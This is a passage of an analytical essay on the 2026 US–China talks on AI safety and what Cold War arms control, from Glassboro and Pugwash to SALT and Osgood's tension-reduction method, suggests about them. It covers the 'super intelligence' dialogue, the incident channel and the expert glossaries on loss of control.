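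Mythos posed a danger that neither government had to blame on the other, because criminals could use it to break into banks in both countries. China had another reason to worry, since an American company owned the model and Chinese software presumably has similar flaws. The release also made AI safety a concern for finance ministries. Bessent's Treasury Department was already helping the 11 largest American banks with their repairs, and he expected similar advances from Google and OpenAI.

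The evidence that Mythos led Beijing to agree to talks is circumstantial. Trump would have made the trip anyway, and Bessent attributed China's interest to the American lead in AI. However, Mythos was the most visible recent proof of that lead.

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two countries had agreed in Beijing in May to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Four months later Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing*, found that they had signed nothing on AI. Specialists had disagreed from the start about what to expect. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum of specialists,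 called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain.

### The September agreement

In early September reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about rumours that AI talks would take place within weeks. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication (邵 and 冯, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). On 20 September Bessent and He met in New York, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, also attended.

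The two governments gave AI very different weight. In Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), Bessent named AI as one of the two main topics and said the sides had agreed to meet again, but gave no details. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) put AI in the headline but covered it in only one closing sentence, after several about trade. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry went further, calling the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The session was the mechanism's eighth round.

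The main American proposal in New York was a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Trump and Xi discussed it at the White House on 24 September, in a conversation of about 90 minutes. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. He appears much keener in the Chinese readout, which reports him saying that the two countries should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on a technology that concerned the future of humanity. Stan (2026) compared the post with the readout in *‘Always under human control’* and noted that the White House had not published its own readout by the next morning.

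The White House released its list of results late on 25 September, under the title *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China released a separate list the next day, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) printed in full. AI was seventh of the eight items, between counter-narcotics and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, which match almost word for word except in these respects:

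| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the direct line | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for all AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text keeps "AI" throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so the two names could lead to a real disagreement about what the dialogue covers, though nothing suggests that this has happened. An exchange held during November would meet the Chinese deadline and, on an ordinary reading, the American one, so the two deadlines differ less than they appear to.

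The agreement created a forum and promised a communication channel. Its stated purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the agreement set no limits on any model, weapon or use of AI. Kissinger and Allison had proposed a similar agenda for the first presidential conversation in 2023. Neither government named a chair, a secretariat or a schedule beyond November. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House also did not define what counts as an incident.

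Both texts call the November session the "next" exchange, which implies that New York was the first. Others treated the dialogue as not yet begun. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. According to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, Mao told the reporter to ask the competent department, without identifying it.

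### Shenzhen and the missing round

Bessent gave the fullest description of the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

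Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI from Xi, who wanted the two countries to communicate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. It also reports that Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation.

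Some outlets, including BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), then reported that the two men had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance attributes the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not gone into what the phrase meant. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor two Reuters reports published on 21 November mention such an agreement, although both Reuters reports discuss what the leaders said about AI. Trump also said on the day of the meeting that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. The evidence shows at most that Trump and Xi both favoured some unspecified minimum.

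The Reuters reports do contain a more definite claim. In one of them, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would be broader than Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with it, but the Chinese account doesn't specifically mention military decisions. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

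It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the two Reuters reports mention a session of the dialogue, so there is no list of participants or result to assess. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If so, the leaders covered AI in the same hour as trade, farm purchases, Iran and Taiwan.

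### Leaders or officials first

Kissinger and Allison wanted the two presidents to start the talks. The record partly supports this approach, since the Woodside summit led to the talks in Geneva and the Beijing summit led to those in New York. Chinese officials also present their work as carrying out what the heads of state have agreed. Xinhua described He Lifeng's delegation in New York as "guided by the important consensus" between the two leaders. An official with that backing can discuss a subject even when doing so might otherwise look like a concession to a rival.

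Presidents have little time and may not want to settle details. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails without defining them. The incident channel, the most concrete result so far, came from officials who met four days before a summit and had a proposal ready for it. The summit gave them a deadline, and the leaders could approve a proposal that their staff had already examined.

SALT combined the two levels for longer. Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov led permanent delegations that worked through the technical questions in Helsinki and Vienna. Kissinger dealt with some of the largest obstacles privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the results in Moscow. The AI talks have had three summits in 2026, with a fourth due in December, but they have no known equivalent of the Smith and Semenov delegations to continue the work between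 summits.

### Finance ministries or security ministries

In 2024 the White House and the two foreign ministries ran the talks. In 2026 the US Treasury, under Scott Bessent, and China's economic vice-premier, He Lifeng, took over, largely because they already had a working forum. By September their teams had settled enough business to make an eighth round worthwhile. Bessent speaks for the administration on China, and he had dealt directly with the risk Mythos posed to banks. Finance ministries are a reasonable place to start if the first aim is to keep criminals away from powerful models.

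Treasury and trade officials are less suited to the military questions. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the understanding about military decisions in a television interview the day after the summit, but he has no authority over how generals use AI. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, which the Chinese government listed separately from the AI dialogue. Testing frontier models requires expertise that neither trade negotiators nor admirals are likely to have.

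The Geneva delegations had more of the right people for security questions but still achieved nothing lasting. A sensible arrangement would keep Bessent and He as sponsors, since both presidents evidently trust them, with technical and military officials in working groups beneath them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the September summit but valued the resulting working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Neither government has said publicly who would sit in a working group on AI. The foreign ministry's answer on 8 October suggests that another office in Beijing is responsible, most probably the commerce ministry or He's office.

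### AI alone, or with chips, trade and Taiwan

A negotiator can try to settle AI separately or link it to other disputes, trading progress on one for progress on another. Nixon and Kissinger favoured linkage in 1969, hoping Moscow would help them over Vietnam in exchange for arms talks, but they got little help. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow. Brezhnev still received him and signed two missile agreements, because he wanted them for their own sake.

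The case for linkage today is that China wants advanced chips, which American export controls withhold and only Washington can release. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from a Washington research institute, judged that Beijing was seeking to prevent new tariffs and export controls. The United States could in theory sell China better chips in exchange for commitments on AI safety. Working on easier issues can also keep the relationship going while harder ones wait. In Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made this argument about farm trade, where he thought quick results could build trust.

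If the United States offered chips in exchange for restraint, however, it would give China the compute to build the models that worry Washington. Chips also make a poor reward when both sides are ambivalent about the sale. At the time of the May summit, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, but none of the licensed chips had shipped by mid-September. In November, Bessent said the Chinese were ordering few of them because they were trying to build their own chip industry.

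Bessent has a different theory of how chips affect the talks. In May he said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think the two countries would be talking if China led. If he is right, export controls help the talks by preserving that lead. The Cold War is a poor precedent for this, since Moscow rejected the American plan of 1946 and accepted limits on missiles only once it had caught up. But a country that trails may still want to talk, to learn what the leader is doing and perhaps slow it down. Bessent's theory therefore fits talks meant to exchange views better than talks meant to set limits. It also doesn't explain the timing, since the United States was ahead in 2024 too, when the Geneva talks failed.

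Bessent added that Washington would build American practices and values into the rules for AI and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official might reasonably conclude from this that the dialogue was meant to keep China in second place permanently.

Beijing objects to the controls in similar terms. At the White House Xi said the right course was to draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". When reporters asked the foreign ministry on 16 November about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Mao replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. The same day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.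 Washington has complaints too. A White House memorandum written by Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios before the May summit accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

None of this stopped the leaders from meeting. The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and China's official summary of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said the Chinese saw such "noises" as a natural part of the relationship. For now Beijing appears willing to talk about AI and complain about chips at the same time, as Brezhnev was willing to sign agreements while American mines lay in Haiphong harbour.

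Taiwan is the greater risk. In July 2024 China suspended its talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation in protest at American arms sales to the island. Xi warned again in Shenzhen that the American side should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks. The AI dialogue has no protection from such a setback. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that, four days after the September summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called exchanges on AI integral to the wider relationship that Xi and Trump were trying to build. That link would make the exchanges easy to suspend if the relationship worsened. An organiser cannot prevent that, but could ask both governments to state in advance that the incident channel would stay open if they suspended everything else, since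 that is when it would be needed most.

### Whether Beijing gains by delay

Sceptics think China benefits from the process and does not need a result. After Shenzhen, Kuo Yu-jen of Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University said the meetings had achieved Xi and the Chinese Communist Party's aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought China had gained strategic space, including on Taiwan and through an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the second of the Reuters reports, quotes both, as well as Shen, who said the Chinese had learned to fulfil their promises step by step. Holding concessions back leaves Beijing with something to bargain with if Washington becomes tougher.

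Kuo and Wang were describing the whole relationship, and their argument is stronger there than for AI. On trade, Beijing can delay farm purchases while it enjoys the truce on tariffs. In the AI talks, the United States has so far given up very little to get China to attend. It has accepted no limit on its own models, and it tightened chip controls during the week of the Shenzhen summit. Delay also hurts the country that is ahead less than the one behind, so long as its companies keep working. It would become harmful to the United States if Washington began to postpone controls or safety rules for fear of upsetting the talks, because it would then be making a real concession just to get another meeting.

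Former officials argued in July that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, Chow reported in the *South China Morning Post*. This benefit is modest, but it does not depend on goodwill. A Chinese delegation that describes how it tests a model reveals something about its methods even if it means to concede nothing. American officials would reveal things too, so they have to decide beforehand what they are prepared to show. The talks provide this insight only if the delegations discuss something specific, and a conversation between leaders in which neither defines his terms provides hardly any.

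### Signs that a dialogue is failing

Readers can judge whether the US–China AI dialogue is working by checking whether it has a date for its next session, named people in charge, and an agenda that appears in both governments' accounts.

Neither government announced a date for the November round, although both could evidently organise and announce a meeting that month when they wanted to. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi set up to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Within a week, the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed the meeting and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon.

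Neither side has named a head for the dialogue. Bessent and He are the obvious candidates because they led the New York session, but an economic official who takes up AI at the end of a trade meeting can easily drop it when trade becomes urgent.

The agendas partly overlap, as both governments mention risks, benefits and human control. But the most practical item on the American list, Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models before release, does not appear in the Chinese accounts of September or November. The Geneva talks are a warning. They had a date and named leaders but led nowhere because each delegation had come to talk about the other's behaviour.

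Silence about the talks is weaker evidence of failure than a cancelled meeting would be, because officials may be meeting in secret. Kissinger and Allison wanted the presidents' conversation to be private, and much of the bargaining over SALT was secret. But Washington and Beijing announced this dialogue and its deadline publicly, so secrecy cannot easily explain why neither would confirm afterwards that the deadline had been met. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could remove the doubt by publishing identical statements with a date, two names and a one-paragraph agenda.

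## Agreeing on what the dangers are

A government makes concessions to avoid a danger only if it believes the danger is real. Suppose Washington fears that terrorists will get hold of a powerful AI model, while Beijing fears that Washington will use the same model to dominate China. An American offer to guard the model more closely would ease Washington's fear but worsen Beijing's. The two governments can hardly bargain over the model until each knows what the other fears.

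The Geneva talks of 2024 failed partly because the two sides had different expectations. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), the former White House official Ryan Hass called the session "shambolic" and said the delegations had come with different ideas of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

Washington and Moscow had a deeper disagreement in 1967, over whether missile defences were dangerous at all, but they signed a treaty limiting them in 1972.

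### Glassboro, 1967

President Johnson met Alexei Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. At lunch on the first day, Johnson asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to explain why the two countries should limit their missile defences.

McNamara believed that missile defences fuelled an arms race. Suppose a country decides it needs 1,000 missiles to deter its rival, and the rival then builds a defence that can stop half of them. The country now needs 2,000 missiles to do the same damage. The rival sees the new missiles and enlarges its defence, and so on. McNamara also thought missiles cost less than the defences against them, so the rival would spend more and end up no safer.

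Kosygin rejected this. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an American summary of the talks, he said offensive weapons caused far more of the world's tension than defences did. He asked what mankind would gain if the two countries banned defences and went on building other weapons. McNamara's remarks about cost shocked him, and he accused the Americans of taking a "commercial approach". McNamara replied that he wanted limits on both kinds of weapon, and Johnson repeated this twice over the two days. Kosygin still complained that the American proposal was too narrow, and then said Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

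The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes Kosygin's reaction to the secrecy of the Soviet system. The armed forces kept nuclear doctrine to themselves, so the party leaders had probably never heard a detailed account of how offence and defence affect each other. But in London that February, according to a record in the National Security Archive, Kosygin had told British ministers that he fully understood the technicalities and cost of missile defence. Suspicion probably mattered as much as ignorance, since the Soviet Union still had fewer missiles than the United States.

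The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave two more practical reasons to his American counterpart, Llewellyn Thompson, who recorded them in a letter of 4 August (National Security Archive, 1967). Dobrynin thought the large audience at lunch had inhibited McNamara, who would have done better to speak to Kosygin alone. The lunch also ended before McNamara had finished. Dobrynin added that a diplomat could not answer the technical arguments made by opponents of an agreement. Thompson took him to mean the Soviet military, so Moscow needed people of its own who could answer the generals on technical questions.

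### What the scientists contributed

Some Soviet scientists were already learning the American argument against missile defences. Since 1957, the Pugwash Conferences had brought together scientists from both blocs to discuss nuclear weapons, when they had almost no other way to meet. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* draws on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista to trace what these meetings achieved. The Americans had come to distrust missile defences before they raised the subject at Pugwash, but the conferences let them argue their case repeatedly, face to face, with people who had come to trust them. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic by the end of the year, after several informal meetings.

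Six months after Glassboro, seven Americans flew to Moscow for three days of Pugwash talks. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, chaired the group, which included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. Doty (1967) had written to an American official beforehand that Kosygin had reportedly approved the idea. Doty had also heard that official talks probably could not begin before the 1968 American election, but that scientists could start at once.

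According to the American minutes (National Security Archive, *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, 1967), Doty opened by saying that lack of contact might have led the two sides to see the nuclear balance differently. He said they could usefully discuss specifics only once they had a common view of the problem, and suggested that they first agree on what was driving the arms race and leave the remedies until later.

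George Rathjens, an American weapons specialist, then said the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences, and might be overreacting. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa asked why Americans praised missile submarines, which are hard to find, but worried about Soviet missiles on mobile launchers. Rathjens answered that submarines were large and the other side could count them during production, whereas mobile missiles on land were harder to see. Kapitsa also said that the Vietnam War deeply divided the two sides, and his colleagues agreed.

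The Americans had changed their position too. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, was pleased to hear them discuss offence and defence together, which he said was very different from 1964. In a later interview, also in the National Security Archive, McNamara said the United States had "proved" to the Soviets that offensive weapons could not be limited without limiting defences. But Kosygin had insisted on treating them together at Glassboro. The Soviets had instead changed their minds about defences, which they came to accept were part of the danger.

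How much the scientists contributed to this change is uncertain. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits two of the Soviet participants, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. Millionshchikov himself claimed more. A presentation from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quotes a 1972 draft report in which he listed six treaties that he thought had resulted from Pugwash proposals. He was reporting to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on 15 years of his own movement's work, so he had an incentive to credit it generously.

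Rani finds strong evidence that the Americans persuaded Soviet scientists, but very little that those scientists persuaded their leaders. Leonid Brezhnev wanted an arms agreement anyway. He may also have concluded that missile defences would not work, in which case he gave up almost nothing by limiting them. Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology and the scientists' warnings were decisive.

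After President Reagan announced a new missile defence programme in 1983, a committee of the Soviet Academy wrote to American scientists, recalling how their predecessors had explained that such defences were futile, according to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* in Physics Today. Some of the committee's members advised Moscow to rely on cheap countermeasures instead of copying the American programme. People from the 1967 meeting also took part in the official SALT talks. Kissinger ran much of the American side, and Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer who had sat across the table from him in 1967, joined the Soviet delegation.

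Agreeing on the dangers is harder for AI negotiators than it was for their Cold War counterparts. Moscow limited a technology that it may already have considered useless, whereas Washington and Beijing both expect frontier AI to be very useful. They are more likely to agree that a particular use or failure is dangerous than that the technology itself is.

### The sentence of 1985

When Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had used almost the same words in speeches since 1982. The statement did not limit any weapons, and the two men went on arguing about missile defence. But each had told his own generals and public that victory in such a war was impossible, which made it harder to justify weapons designed to win one. Two years later they signed the INF Treaty.

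China has endorsed the sentence as well, repeating it in January 2022 with the United States and the three other nuclear powers that the Nonproliferation Treaty recognises.

The sentence was short enough for both governments to publish in the same words, and neither had to admit that it was weaker or at fault. There is no equivalent for AI yet. Kissinger's suggestion in 2022 that Biden and Xi should renounce a high-tech war with each other came closest, but it did not address the dangers AI might pose without a war.

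### The expert channels on AI

The longest-running talks between American and Chinese specialists on AI and security began in October 2019. Brookings runs them with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants, mostly former officials, scholars and technical experts, meet quietly in neutral countries. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026).

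The group soon found that its members were using the same words for different things, so it decided to write two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, and compare them. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions, to which the group added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The work is slow. At the February 2025 round, the two teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each wrote its own definition of nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

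The term "loss of control" shows why agreeing on the dangers takes time. In CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the Chinese team wrote that Chinese literature had no definition of the term for AI, so the team started from the ordinary meaning of control. It then separated two cases, one in which a system stops following its rules or its users' wishes, and one in which people lose the ability to manage it. A drone that flies the wrong way because of a software fault fits the first case even if its operator can still switch it off, but an official who used the term only for the second would not call this a loss of control. The teams were still clarifying the term in Munich a year later.

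Brookings claims one clear success with governments for its discussion group. The group agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of the group's discussions laid the groundwork for that statement. The order of events is consistent with this claim, but Brookings is judging its own project, and the principle was already fairly well known.

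The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They met in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and published a statement each time. In the Beijing statement, they warned that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (quoted in Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*), and proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published later in Noema, proposes that developers be required to show their own governments that a system will stay within such lines. An international body would set standards, and countries could deny market access to those who ignored them.

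The scientists in these dialogues know more about frontier models than most former diplomats do, and they have agreed on stronger language than any government has. It is harder to show that they influenced governments. The September 2026 agreement sets no red lines and doesn't require models to be tested. It does include a channel for reporting incidents, which the scientists had also recommended, but so had Ruhl and several others.

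Other expert groups treat AI as one subject among many. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, held the eighth round of its dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. The committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) reports that former officials, scholars and business people discussed AI alongside semiconductors and mobile networks, and wrote recommendations for both governments. A "Track 1.5" dialogue, in which serving officials join the experts, met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, a month before the Washington summit. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society of New York took part, and that AI was on the agenda.

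In 2023, Kissinger and Allison proposed a group closer to power than any of these, made up of scientists whom the US and Chinese presidents would appoint and hear from directly. The September agreement did not create such a group, so private institutions still do most of this work.

### Whether Chinese participants can speak freely

Sceptics of expert dialogues often say that Chinese participants repeat their government's position and have no power to change it. Some of what those participants publish supports this criticism. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) collects essays by members of the Tsinghua team. In it, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and praises Beijing's openness to dialogue, but asks for no comparable change from China.

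R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, defends the dialogue on other grounds. He said in the Brookings podcast that such groups let people explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". Serving officials don't have time for hundreds of hours of discussion, so they depend on others to work out the possibilities. The dialogue serves this purpose even if the Chinese side is cautious, as long as someone in Beijing reads the notes.

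The Soviet scientists also had little freedom. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists nine Soviet observers at the talks that Kissinger attended, including two generals and a KGB colonel. Shchukin was deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry. These men presumably discouraged candour, but through them the American argument could reach the people in the Soviet state who most needed to hear it. The Americans were not wholly independent either. Doty told his hosts that his group's views on the nuclear balance were close to the administration's.

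The lack of independence is therefore a smaller problem than the sceptics suppose, and the doubt about influence is more serious. Even with half a century of hindsight and some open archives, Rani could not establish that the Pugwash scientists changed a Soviet leader's mind. Nobody outside Beijing is likely to know soon whether Xiao and her colleagues have changed anyone's mind. American organisers can improve the odds of influence by inviting people who advise ministries or test models, and by keeping the subject technical. The Tsinghua team was most candid when it admitted that Chinese writers had not defined loss of control.

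### Which dangers each side names

Neither government has published a ranking of AI dangers for the talks, so any comparison of their priorities has to rely on what officials and experts choose to mention.

| Danger | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists or criminals | Bessent names the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities | Xiao names cyberattacks and biological misuse |
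| Loss of control | Bessent lists uncontrollable AI agents as a possible topic | Xi calls for human control; Sun lists loss of control among shared risks |
| Accidents in military systems | Bessent reports agreement on human involvement in military decisions | Xiao fears that a malfunction could look like an attack |
| The other side's lead | Export controls aim to keep China behind | Xiao criticises the language of "winning the AI race" |

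The two sides come closest to agreement on misuse, because neither has to blame the other for it. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports Bessent's list of threats that the talks might address. The list covers cyber and biology, the same fields Xiao had named a few months earlier. Edelman heard similar worries from Chinese specialists, though he doubted that Trump and Xi could discuss anything as sensitive as biological weapons.

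They also use similar language about loss of control, but it is less clear that they mean the same thing. Xi treats human control as a general principle, while Bessent's phrase describes a particular kind of software failure. In September the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged officials to have "a serious conversation" about humans losing control of frontier models, which suggests that the subject was not already at the top of the American agenda.

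The Chinese experts are more willing to describe the danger of military accidents than to open the systems involved to scrutiny. Xiao argues that governments may struggle to tell a technical fault from a deliberate attack. But her colleague Sun Chenghao advises both countries to build on the principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues". He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants experts to look for narrower red lines.

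The two countries are most divided over the danger of the other side leading in AI, because each objects to what the other does to prevent it. This danger also affects how they talk about everything else. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. At a UN meeting on AI in July, the American delegate had stressed adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. A Chinese official could easily read the American statements as proof that Washington cares more about winning than about safety, while an American could as easily suspect that Beijing talks about safety to slow the United States.

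Experts disagree about how much of this the governments can usefully discuss. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a survey that asked two groups to rate possible topics by importance and chance of progress. Specialists in US–China relations gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Participants in Track II talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. They know the Chinese side better, but they have also chosen to spend their time on dialogue, which is a reason to treat their optimism with some caution. Washington and Beijing can work on both of the specialists' two topics without first settling who is ahead.

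### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The September texts added a new vocabulary problem, because the American one used the name "super intelligence" and the Chinese one used "AI". Beijing has kept to its own term. On 28 September Guo told reporters that China was ready for exchanges through "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

Such differences complicated arms control during the Cold War. When SALT began, the Soviet delegation defined a "strategic" weapon as any that could reach the other side's territory. That included American aircraft based in Europe but excluded Soviet missiles that could hit only America's allies. The Americans counted weapons with intercontinental range. The definition determined whose weapons the treaty would limit, and the two sides reached the first agreement only by leaving those aircraft out.

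Nobody has tried to gain a similar advantage from "super intelligence", and the two governments evidently know that they are talking about the same forum. The risk would arise if they made a specific promise, such as to warn each other of every "super intelligence incident". A Chinese lawyer could then say that superintelligence, as scientists use the word, does not exist yet and that China therefore has nothing to report. An American who used the term for all AI would consider this a breach. The White House usage also takes away the usual name for a system far more capable than people, which many researchers fear losing control of. A single line stating that both names cover all AI systems would remove most of the difficulty without either president having to give up his preferred word.

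### How to tell whether they agree

Shared definitions are the easiest evidence of agreement to check. The experts have two side-by-side glossaries, which let each team see what the other means by a term, but neither government has adopted a definition from them. Agreeing on even one term would help. The most urgent is "incident", because the two governments have promised a channel for reporting incidents.

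The readouts are a stricter test, since each government chooses its published words with its own public in mind. In September both texts referred to "risks and benefits" without naming any risk. After Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of human involvement in military decisions and Xinhua wrote of keeping AI under human control. Both came closer to naming a danger but left it vague. If both governments named a specific one, such as criminals stealing a frontier model, their officials would at least know what to prevent.

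Officials may also begin to repeat the experts' findings. Bessent's list of uncontrollable agents and weapons for non-state groups closely resembles the agenda of the Munich round seven months earlier, but he could have got it from American companies or from the alarm over Mythos. Shared wording would be better evidence. If a joint text on loss of control distinguished between a system that breaks its rules and people who can no longer manage it, as the Tsinghua team did, the experts could reasonably claim some of the credit.

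## Holding back without a treaty

A government can give up a weapon or a practice before its rival agrees that there is any danger. If the rival then does the same, both observe a limit they never negotiated. Kissinger and Allison counted such tacit limits as arms control, but they did not explain how one country could bring them about. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, had proposed a method around 1960.

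### Osgood's method

Osgood thought each superpower saw the other as so hostile that it took every offer for a trick. He wanted one of them to change that image by announcing a policy of reducing tension, taking a small step, and inviting the other side to respond with one of its own. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report of his talk to a Harvard student peace group, the step should be peaceful in itself and offer "a template for equivalent activities on the other side". One example was an early-warning system that worked in both directions, so that Moscow could see that no American attack was coming.

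He called the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints his six rules. The government's steps should become riskier only as the rival reciprocates. They should cover science, trade and law as well as weapons, and the rival should not be able to predict the next one. The government must be sincere, must announce each step publicly with an invitation to respond, and must keep going for a considerable time even if the rival does not reciprocate.

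*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other ways to encourage a rival to reciprocate, using the example of a government that already plans to scrap some warheads. Under GRIT, the government removes 50 from their missiles, says that more will follow and invites the rival to do something similar. Under tit-for-tat, it removes 50 without asking for anything, and removes more only if the rival acts too. Under conditional reciprocity, it offers to remove 100 if the rival removes 100.

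### When restraint pays

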